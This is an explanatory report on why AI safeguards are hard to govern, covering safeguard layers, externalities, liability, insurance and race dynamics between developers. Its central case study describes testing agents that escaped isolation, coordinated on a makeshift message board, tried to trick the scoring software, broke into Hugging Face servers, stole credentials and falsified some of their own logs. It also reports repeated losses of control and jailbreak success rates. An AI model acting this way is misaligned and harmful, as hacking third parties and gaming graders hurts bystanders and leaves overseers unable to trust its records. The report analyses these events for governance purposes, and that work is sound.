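# Why safeguards for AI systems are hard to govern: competition, contested uses and limited interpretability

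## What are safeguards for AI systems, and who sets them?

A safeguard for an AI system is any measure meant to keep the system from doing harm or helping someone else do it. The press often calls these measures "guardrails". They include how a company trains a model, the software that screens the model's answers, the terms a customer accepts, and the decision whether to release the model at all. A few companies make most of these decisions because only a few train the most capable models. The best known are OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. General-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their day are called frontier models. Governing their safeguards means deciding which ones a developer must have and finding out whether they work, and both have proved hard.

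### From training to agents

A frontier model is a network of simple processing units, and what it can do depends on the strength of the connections between them, called weights. Developers set the weights through training rather than writing out the model's behaviour line by line. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes this process. In pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they train the model further on chosen examples, reward the outputs they want and penalise the others. They then combine the model with other software to make a system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system in which OpenAI combined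 several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and other components.

Developers build an agent by combining a model with tools, such as a memory, a web browser and control of a computer, and with code that lets the model plan a step, take it, and use the result to plan the next one. This makes a considerable difference for safeguards, because a person can read a chatbot's bad answer and ignore it, whereas an agent may have acted before anyone looks.

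### The layers of safeguard

No single safeguard is reliable, so developers use several at once, hoping that one will catch what another misses. For example, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from a lawsuit that grew out of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, lists three protections on the commercial version of Anthropic's model, Claude: training, real-time detection of harmful activity, and a usage policy. Before a model reaches customers, a developer can also limit who gets it, or decline to train or release it.

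Training is the innermost layer of safeguards. A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data, reward the model for refusing harmful requests, and attack its own model to train it against those attacks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, reported that such methods had improved, but that attackers given ten tries at slipping a model disguised instructions still succeeded about half the time. A high refusal rate therefore offers little protection against someone who keeps trying. If the tries were independent, a model that resisted fourteen attacks in fifteen would still fall to at least one of ten about half the time. Independence is a simplification, because real attackers learn from their failures.

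If a developer keeps a model's weights private, only the developer can change what training has put into the model. Outsiders can see and probe the model's answers, but Kumari notes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of the testing still happens inside the companies. Insiders don't have a clear view either. In a November 2026 paper, Anthropic researchers warned that refusal rates and single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops.

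Filters and monitors are software around the model that reads prompts and answers and can flag or block them. The US District Court for the Northern District of California recorded how these safeguards differ between two versions of Claude. On commercial Claude, they detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, the version for national security users, a monitor only gives prompts a risk score. It cannot block an answer, and Anthropic cannot read the scores, so the company cannot use the monitor it designed to learn whether anyone is misusing the model. The commercial settings caused a different problem for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. In 2025, commercial Claude refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners adapted the service to the agency's work.

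A usage policy is a set of contract terms in which customers promise not to use the model for certain purposes. The policy for Claude's military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, and it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not enforce those prohibitions by technical means and could not directly see what the military did with the model. The developer can propose new terms but needs the customer's agreement, and only the customer knows whether it is keeping them. This layer is separate from training, because a contract does not change the model. When a federal appeals court upheld a separate Pentagon measure against the company in September 2026, its majority noted that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude", according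 to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That phrase refers to restrictions in the model itself rather than in the contract.

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, critics of current AI rules point out that car makers must allow for "ordinary abuse" of their vehicles, even if a contract forbids it. By that standard, an AI developer could not meet its duty just by banning a use it could easily foresee.

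Developers can also limit access to a model. They can keep the weights on their own computers and sell use of the model, either to everybody or to selected customers. Or they can publish the weights, which makes the model "open-weight" and lets anyone download, run and alter it. Publication weakens every layer described so far, because the developer cannot recall the model and whoever runs it decides whether to keep the filters. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have tried to make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge before publication, but that others have undone this by training the model on fewer than 100 examples. They also estimate that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones in late 2025. If that gap holds, a developer that withholds a capability only delays its spread, perhaps not for long.

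Theft of a model's weights has the same effect as publication, except that even the developer may not know it has happened. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has therefore set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

The outermost layer of safeguards is the decision not to train or release a model. In the most recent case, Mathur reports, Anthropic moved the pre-training of its next frontier model from November 2026 to January 2027 to strengthen its security and alignment work (alignment is the effort to make a model follow human intentions). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September because an internal model had bypassed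 safeguards and reached the internet. Each company decided alone and could have decided otherwise, and the public knows only the reasons the companies gave.

Declining to release a model is also a limited safeguard, because the developer can keep using it internally. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have been asking whether their strongest internal models are too capable to release safely, according to an Axios report cited in Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts such internal models among the systems that outsiders understand least.

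### Four sources of rules

A developer's safety framework is a published policy that states which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 12 companies with one by November 2025, more than twice as many as a year before. The developer writes the framework and can rewrite it. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), for example, the company set itself a goal in February 2026 of building an internal method for getting past its own filters against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders whom Anthropic pays to find such weaknesses. Anthropic compared an automated system's results against its biological weapons filters with those of the outsiders, declared the goal complete in October, ahead of its deadline, and removed it from the list. The outsiders' results make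 this a better test than a purely internal one, but the company still chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now plan a joint standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, which would move the drafting from each company to a group of them.

Usage policies come from contracts with customers. They bind only the parties and can differ between customers, as the military version of Claude's policy did. People harmed by a customer's use of the model have had no part in writing the terms.

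Law can bind developers without their agreement and protect people who have signed no contract, but there is little of it so far. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes risk management as largely voluntary, though a few legal regimes are beginning to make parts of it compulsory. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) covers 24 countries up to the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reducing risks and controlling deployment, and fewer than 30% had them for reporting incidents and near misses. These figures are based on public documents, so they reflect the arrangements countries have on paper and don't measure how well they work.

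A government can affect AI safeguards as a buyer by setting one contract term in advance for every seller. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, instructed his department to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services. The provision removes the seller's contractual limits on use and leaves only those in law, which are few. A purchasing rule could instead require more safeguards. Such a rule needs no vote in a legislature, and a company can avoid it only by giving up the sale.

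The essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute objects that current rules leave developers and deployers to judge their own risks. It also argues that harm arises from how people and organisations use a model, so work on the model alone may reduce hazards without reducing harm. Other scholars cited in the essay argue that no one else has the expertise or the resources. The essay accepts that firms have the expertise but argues that this is not enough, because they lack independence and do not represent the public. This seems right, although it does not by itself show who could judge the risks instead.

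### Four obstacles, and an older list of three

Four obstacles make safeguards hard to govern:

- People who never chose an AI system can suffer when its safeguards fail.
- Developers compete, and one that spends time or money on safeguards may lose ground to those that do not.
- Governments, companies and citizens do not agree on which uses of a system are acceptable.
- Developers can neither fully predict what a new system will do nor fully explain what it has done.

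*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) divides the difficulty of governing AI into three problems. The "unexpected capabilities problem" is that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and go undetected. The "deployment safety problem" is that preventing a model in general use from causing harm is hard. The "proliferation problem" is that capabilities spread quickly to other people. For example, Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. The problems make one another worse, since a developer may publish a model before anybody knows what it can do.

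Unexpected capabilities correspond to the failure of prediction in the fourth obstacle. Deployment safety resembles the disagreement over uses but is a different problem. Anderljung and colleagues describe a developer who cannot see whether a model's copywriting skill is serving a company's internal messages or a propagandist's campaign. Anthropic and the Pentagon knew which uses they were arguing about, so better detection would not have brought them closer to agreement. Proliferation has no counterpart among the four obstacles, but it leaves bystanders more exposed because it puts models where no developer can supervise them.

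The list of three problems omits competition and mostly describes models rather than the firms that make them. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) adds two more problems, that frontier risks are inherently hard to assess and that developers do not follow best practice in managing them. Competition is one possible explanation for the developers' conduct.

CeSIA's *Governance Foundations*, a textbook chapter on AI governance, observes that the usual ways of governing a technology assume predictable uses and a controllable path of development, as when regulators approve a medicine for a stated purpose based on clinical trials. Aviation regulators can make that assumption because few firms build large airliners, crashes are visible to everyone, people agree on what an airliner is for, and engineers understand the physics of flight. Regulators of general-purpose AI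 models, however, have no stated purpose to test the models against.

This contrast between AI and commercial aircraft is too simple. Few companies develop frontier AI either, because building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, though others can copy and alter an AI system more cheaply than an aircraft. People agree on what commercial aircraft should do, but they argue about the purpose of military aircraft much as they argue about military AI. Understanding the physics of flight also doesn't guarantee that engineers or regulators understand a particular aircraft. Regulators had certified Boeing's 737 MAX, but two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after their flight-control software acted on faulty sensor readings.

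## Who is harmed when a safeguard fails?

When an AI safeguard fails, the people harmed may have had no dealings with the company that built the system, whereas the passengers on the two 737 MAX flights had at least bought tickets. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for others to download. Hugging Face had no part in the test and at first did not know who had attacked it.

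Economists call a cost that falls on people other than those who made the decision an externality. The usual example is a factory that saves money by dumping its waste into a river, harming people who fish downstream. Similarly, an AI developer decides how much to spend on safeguards but suffers only part of the harm when they fail.

### Costs the developer does not count

For example, suppose a developer can earn an extra $100 million by releasing a model before finishing its safety tests, but doing so adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a $10 billion accident. The expected cost to society is 2% of $10 billion, or $200 million, which is twice the developer's gain. If the developer would bear only a tenth of the damage, through court awards and lost customers, its own expected cost would be $20 million, so it would release the model early. Early release would stop being profitable only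 if the developer had to bear at least half the damage.

The example leaves out benefits to everyone else. If early release were also worth $150 million to users, beyond what they paid, society would gain $50 million overall. The externality therefore makes the developer's profit a poor guide to whether early release is wrong, but it doesn't prove that it is. It also means that some of the people who carry the risk get nothing in return.

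*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument about real developers. A company that restricts a dangerous capability, or guards its weights against theft, bears the cost while most of the benefit goes to society. The paper calls this moral hazard, the economists' term for taking more risk because somebody else will bear the consequences.

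### Why the least careful developer matters most

A bystander is exposed to the risks from every developer at once. If ten developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a serious accident in a given year, the chance that all ten avoid one is 0.98^10, or about 82%, so the chance of at least one accident is about 18%.

Now suppose that nine of the companies cut their risk by three-quarters, to 0.5%, while the tenth rushes and has a 10% risk. The chance of an accident is 1 − (0.995^9 × 0.90), or about 14%, so the public is only slightly safer. If the nine eliminated their risk, the chance would still be 10%. If the tenth instead cut its risk to 0.5% like the others, the chance would fall to about 5%.

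This arithmetic leaves out how severe each accident is. A careless developer with a weak model may do less damage than a fairly careful one with the strongest model. Identifying the "least careful" developer therefore requires considering what each developer's models can do.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because developers use similar methods and much of the same software. At the extreme, all ten might share one hidden flaw that has a 2% chance of causing an accident at every company in the same year. The chance of any accident would then fall from 18% to 2%, but the chance of all ten companies having accidents in the same year would rise from about one in 100,000 trillion to one in fifty.

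The same thing can happen among the customers of a single developer. If a hospital and its backup provider rely on the same model, a fault in the model can disable both, and neither may know that the other uses it. People usually cope with a failure by turning to an alternative, which does not work if the alternative has failed for the same reason.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Copies of one model share faults even more closely than rival models do, and the July break-in involved hundreds of copies. OpenAI published its findings on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report. Three researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published their own account the same day.

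OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software, so it could decide which safeguards they needed. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to exploit a weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, in isolated environments with no internet access. To measure the models' full ability, it had switched off some of the safeguards that customers' versions have. Nobody asked the agents to attack Hugging Face or any other real company.

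Some of the 898 tasks may have been impossible, since no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them. Agents stuck on these 198 tasks began leaving messages for one another on an internal OpenAI service. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used this improvised message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were mainly looking for clues about how the test's scoring software worked so that they could trick it. This was pointless even as a way to cheat, because OpenAI's version of the software did not make the check that the agents were trying to get round.

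The 700 agents were copies of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that did most of the damage. Wijk and colleagues report that 533 agents were active on the message board once the attack was under way, and that more than 90% of them quickly joined in. A few refused, so copies of a model do not all behave alike. But a safeguard that relied on each agent's good conduct would have failed hundreds of times for much the same reason.

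Hugging Face was harmed most. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* reports that they also gained access to five datasets belonging to Hugging Face's customers. The agents also took over an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used somebody's account at a company that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1".

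OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, but that relationship did not include consent to an attack. The Modal customer and the owner of the Organization 1 account were further removed from OpenAI. The agents came across them because an application or a credential of theirs was open to the internet.

OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced it to the ExploitGym test but advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the internal service, the security team took it offline. Testing resumed two days later. OpenAI says the leaders handling the incident had not understood that the agents were communicating.

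The main break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected it with its own AI-assisted monitoring and reported it to law enforcement. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the break-in public on 16 July, when the company did not yet know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an alert inside OpenAI led to a new investigation. On 20 July OpenAI's investigators found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, connected the two cases, and told Hugging Face. OpenAI announced its responsibility on 21 July, eight days after the break-in ended.

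Accounts of this sequence differ. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in a lawsuit against OpenAI in November, says that by OpenAI's own account, it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it. OpenAI's technical report says that OpenAI found the connection and contacted Hugging Face.

The outside investigation cannot confirm that OpenAI missed warnings. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, unpaid, and concentrated on the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account, although they say they noted any important removal. They did not check OpenAI's own reports, which are the only source for the missed warnings. But a company facing lawsuits has little reason to invent evidence of its own mistakes.

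OpenAI's safeguards did not stop the attack, and Hugging Face had to detect and contain it. The damage was small compared with what it might have been. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered the public models and datasets on its site, which could have harmed anyone who downloaded them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That figure should not be given much weight, because he called it a worry, gave no calculation, and was arguing for slower development across the industry. His narrower point, that equally disobedient agents with greater abilities could have done far more harm, is more convincing.

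The example of early release also doesn't fully fit this case, because the model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to sell. Bystanders were exposed to it before it had any customers, and nobody could have avoided it by choosing another product.

### Other incidents, and the trouble with counting them

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports another case from 2026, in which California alleges that OpenAI models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June. The people whose information is on such sites are far removed from the developer. An Australian who uses the online portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, for example, has no contract with OpenAI and cannot choose a different government to hold their medical records.

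Anthropic has had failures too. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests going back to April, and that harmful software published by one of the models had run on 15 systems. The misconfiguration brought these organisations into the tests whether or not they had any business with Anthropic. Amodei says that similar but less severe incidents have happened "across the industry", and an OpenAI spokesman has said that every major AI lab has identified the problem. Those descriptions would cover Google and Meta, but neither man named a victim of an incident at either company, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in presenting its problem as industry-wide.

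Public counts of AI incidents are rising. Stanford University's AI Index 2026 lists 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a 55% increase. The rise is weak evidence that AI systems are becoming more dangerous, because people are also using them more. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites US census figures in which the share of large American companies using AI rose from 33% to 42% between January and August 2026. If use is growing faster than incidents, the average use is becoming safer even though the count is rising.

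Counting incidents also gives very different events the same weight. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) is a single entry in an incident monitor, although it concerns an attack by hundreds of agents. The entry dates from 20 July, the day before OpenAI disclosed its role, and attributes the attack only to "an autonomous AI agent". Anyone counting incidents by developer that day would have missed OpenAI's involvement.

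The most serious weakness is that developers know about incidents that the public doesn't. OpenAI told California's investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but Sài Gòn Giải Phóng, relaying a report by NBC News, says the company had made only 27 of these cases public. Not all of the 80 were attacks on other people, but this one company's total is equal to more than a fifth of Stanford's worldwide count for 2025.

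### What liability and insurance can correct

Legal liability addresses the externality directly by making whoever causes the damage pay for it. If the developer in the invented example expected to be liable for the full $10 billion, it would face an expected cost of $200 million and would finish its tests. No regulator would need to tell it which tests to run. Liability can also compensate the victims, unlike a fine paid to the government.

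One limit on liability is that a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose the developer is fully liable but is worth only $1 billion. An accident would bankrupt it, but it cannot lose more than $1 billion, so it counts 2% of that, or $20 million. The figure would be the same if the law made it responsible for only a tenth of the damage.

The largest developers have much more to lose. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies that can raise that much could probably survive a $10 billion judgment. It is much less clear that they could pay for the kind of accident Amodei describes, and no payment would make up for any deaths it caused.

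Victims also have to prove who caused the harm and how. On 16 July Hugging Face could not tell whether its attacker had used a commercial model or an open-weight one. It was lucky that OpenAI had kept records, matched the credentials and admitted responsibility. If criminals had been running the agents on their own computers, Hugging Face might never have found out who was responsible.

Records can also mislead. The agents tried to alter the logs of their own actions to fool the scoring software, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the logs they evaluated. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent investigators to be able to rerun the models involved, read complete logs and interview staff. Few victims could get that access without the developer's cooperation or a court order.

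Causation is even harder to prove when the harm comes through another person's actions. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) mentions a suit by the Canadian province of British Columbia over a mass school shooting. The province alleges that OpenAI failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT. To connect that failure with the deaths, a court would have to consider what the police would have done with a report.

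The Hugging Face case is now testing how far existing law reaches. In September a public interest law group sued OpenAI, arguing that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group wants a court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, and OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

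California followed with a lawsuit on 16 November. It argues that the attack was foreseeable, that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance (conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people), and that the company misled the public about its safety. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge common to every major lab, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This is a weak defence against the foreseeability claim, because a problem known to the whole industry is easier to foresee. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

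California is seeking small civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a judge counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the penalties would total $400,000. A judge could count violations differently. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it operates. Those orders could cost OpenAI far more than the penalties and would do more to change its incentives.

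Insurance can help when a developer cannot afford to compensate the people it harms, because the insurer can pay instead. Insurers can also encourage care before any accident happens, by charging careless developers more or inspecting developers before agreeing to cover them. But insurers need a record of past losses to set the right price, and the public record of AI incidents is poor.

A more basic difficulty is that AI failures can be correlated. An insurer can pay for one customer's accident because most of its other customers did not have one that year. A flaw in a model that thousands of customers use could produce thousands of claims at once. Insurers protect themselves by capping payouts and excluding some kinds of loss. In the example, a policy capped at $1 billion would leave somebody else to cover $9 billion of the damage. If a victim's own business policy excludes harm from AI,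 the victim pays for the damage.

The nuclear industry faced the same difficulty. Ordinary American home insurance excludes nuclear accidents, and Congress created a separate scheme for reactor operators in 1957. A later amendment requires all operators to contribute if the damage from an accident at one plant exceeds that plant's insurance. This gives careful operators a financial reason to worry about the least careful one, an incentive that AI developers mostly lack.

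### Why an open-weight release cannot be recalled

A developer that keeps its model private can at least limit the damage by withdrawing it. After the break-in, OpenAI shut down the family of research models responsible and locked away their weights. Withdrawal can take longer than expected, even when a company has full control of its own computers. OpenAI believed it had finished by 23 July, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version that was still running.

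Nobody can recall a published model, because strangers hold copies of the files. If the developer finds a flaw, it can publish a corrected version, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep using it. A car maker can recall a faulty car because official records show who owns it, but no such record exists for copies of a file. A court can order the developer to stop distributing the weights, but it cannot order unknown people in other countries to delete their copies. Meta faced this problem in 2023, when users posted LLaMA's weights online.

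A developer that waits can still publish a model later, but it cannot undo publication. When no one is sure what the model can do, that is a good reason to wait, although waiting also keeps the model from people who would have used it well.

Hugging Face was among them. When it tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, their filters blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. Hugging Face says that AI analysis let it do in hours what would usually take days. The company earns its money from hosting models like this one, and it stressed that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. The episode does show that safeguards can fail bystanders by being too strict, and that an open model can help bystanders defend themselves. However, attackers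 can download the same model, and OpenAI expects open models to match the abilities of its own agents soon.

### Is the exposure universal?

Anyone might be a bystander, but this may not make exposure universal. Saeri and colleagues examined a closely related question in late 2025 with a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The 272 experts rated how vulnerable seven groups were to each of 24 risks from AI, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely).

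AI users and "affected stakeholders", a category that includes members of the public and employees subject to AI decisions, had median ratings of 4 to 5 on nearly all the risks. Developers were typically rated 3 to 4, mostly because of possible lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputations. The companies that supply computing power and data were rated 2 on most risks. Developers and governments were rated highest on responsibility for dealing with the risks, and the public was near the bottom. One expert wrote that affected stakeholders "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk".

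Exposure is very wide but far from equal, and it is lowest for some of the companies that profit from AI. Information, finance and national security are the most exposed industries, while hotels, restaurants and farming are among the least. These are expert opinions, not measurements of harm. The study also puts nearly the whole public into one or two groups, so it cannot show whether a failure would hurt a pensioner more than a software engineer.

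People also differ in how well they can protect themselves. OpenAI's leaders have argued for "resilience", meaning that society should adapt to AI as it adapted to cars, with better roads, seat belts and traffic laws. Hugging Face was resilient in this sense. It had automated monitoring, skilled staff and outside specialists, and recovered quickly. A small clinic has none of these, and buying them would mean paying to guard against risks that others created.

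A more hopeful argument is that if anybody could be the next victim, people who agree on little else have a common interest in better safeguards and will support rules. The reaction to the break-in provides some evidence for this. The Republican attorneys general of Alabama and Pennsylvania joined a coalition of states that demanded answers from OpenAI, and the Alabama Attorney General (2026) followed up with a subpoena. California's attorney general, a Democrat, later sued. Amodei, a competitor, urged every frontier developer to act as if the incident had happened to them.

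But people can be exposed to a risk without recognising it. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri and colleagues searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest companies for acknowledgement of the same 24 risks. They estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 companies acknowledged none of them. Companies in more vulnerable industries were more likely to mention a risk, but even those in industries that the experts had rated "extremely vulnerable" usually did not.

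Recognition might not be enough anyway. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups whose members each have a large stake tend to organise better than large groups whose members each have a small one. A possible AI accident is one worry among many for most of the public, whereas a rule that delays a release could cost a developer $100 million. A visible accident can change this for a while by giving the public an event to be angry about. The researchers collected nearly all their company documents in early 2026, several months before the break-in at Hugging Face, so their figures cannot show whether the break-in had that effect on business.

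## Why does competition push developers to spend less on safety?

Even a developer willing to pay for a delay may lose customers if it spends three more months testing a model and its rivals don't. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes how this pressure spreads. When one company spends less on safety to develop faster, it improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to cut their own safety spending. The result can be a race to the bottom, which may continue until even the winner barely gains from winning.

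The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues rated competitive dynamics and dangerous capabilities as jointly the most severe of the 24 risks. On average, they estimated a 16.6% chance that competition would cause a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, within five years if nobody took new precautions. They put the chance at 10% or less with "pragmatic" precautions, so they seem to think the problem can be reduced.

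### Two games between two developers

Suppose two developers each choose once between being careful and going fast, without knowing the other's choice. The numbers show how good each outcome is for a developer.

| Outcome | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 3 each | 4 each |
| Both fast | 1 each | 2 each |
| One fast, one careful | 4 for the fast one, 0 for the careful one | 3 for the fast one, 0 for the careful one |

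Game theorists call the first game a prisoner's dilemma. Against a careful rival, a developer gets 4 by going fast and 3 by being careful. Against a fast rival, it gets 1 by going fast and 0 by being careful. Both developers therefore go fast and get 1 each, although both would have preferred 3. An inspector who confirmed that the rival was careful would not help, because the developer would still gain by going fast. Somebody has to change the payoffs, and a fine of more than 1 for going fast would be enough. Going fast would then yield less than 3 against a careful rival and less than 0 against a fast one, so being careful would be better in both cases.

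In the second game, known as a stag hunt, a developer does better to be careful if its rival is careful (4 rather than 3) and to go fast if its rival goes fast (2 rather than 0). Its choice therefore depends on how likely it thinks the rival is to be careful. If that probability is q, being careful is worth 4q on average and going fast is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q, so being careful is better only if q is more than two-thirds. Two developers who both want the careful outcome can still end up going fast because neither is sure enough of the other. In this game, an inspector who could show each developer what the other was doing would solve most of the problem. The developers would still have to slow down at about the same time, because whichever slowed down first would risk getting 0.

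The games differ less when they are repeated. In the first game, suppose each developer stays careful until the other goes fast, and then goes fast forever. A developer that cheats gets 4 once and 1 in each later round, instead of 3 every time. If the chance of another round is always above one in three, a developer does better on average by staying careful. The developers then enforce the agreement themselves, but only if they can see each other's conduct. The threat of retaliation also fails against a developer that expects to win outright, because it isn't worried about a next round.

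Which of the two games developers are in depends partly on how dangerous they think the technology is. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose progress could cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits. When the risk is low compared with the profit from going further, each firm keeps going whatever its rival does, as in the first game. When the risk is high, each firm prefers to stop if its rival stops and to keep going otherwise, as in the second game.

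Public statements by some developers fit the second game. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better, but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Such statements are weak evidence, because a developer in the first game would also want its rivals to slow down and would have reason to sound cooperative.

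*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rejects the first game as a description of AI and includes sliders for readers to enter their own estimates of the chance of doom. Which game applies depends on that estimate, so developers who disagree about the risk can face different payoffs. A developer who thinks disaster is likely has the payoffs of the second game, while one who thinks it is a fantasy has those of the first. If the two compete, the unworried developer will go fast, and the worried one, knowing this, will go fast as well.

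### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, analysed a race with any number of teams, each of which chooses how careful to be. Their model has four main variables:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, μ.
- s is the level of safety that a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
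- e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing to another, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as it minds a disaster).

Each team's score is its capability c minus its safety level s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended. Suppose one team has a capability of 0.9 and chooses a safety level of 0.8, while another has a capability of 0.7 and chooses 0.5. Their scores are 0.1 and 0.2, so the less capable team wins and the chance of disaster is 50%.

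If the winner avoids a disaster, it gets a payoff of 1 and every other team gets 1 − e. If a disaster happens, every team gets 0. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

The calculation is simplest when no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut makes disaster more likely by ε, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

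There are similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Setting μ at 2 gives these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

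The percentages come from a hypothetical race, so only the comparisons between them matter. Less enmity means less risk, because a team that can accept a rival's success has less reason to gamble. More teams usually mean more risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill counts for a lot. For example, if μ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

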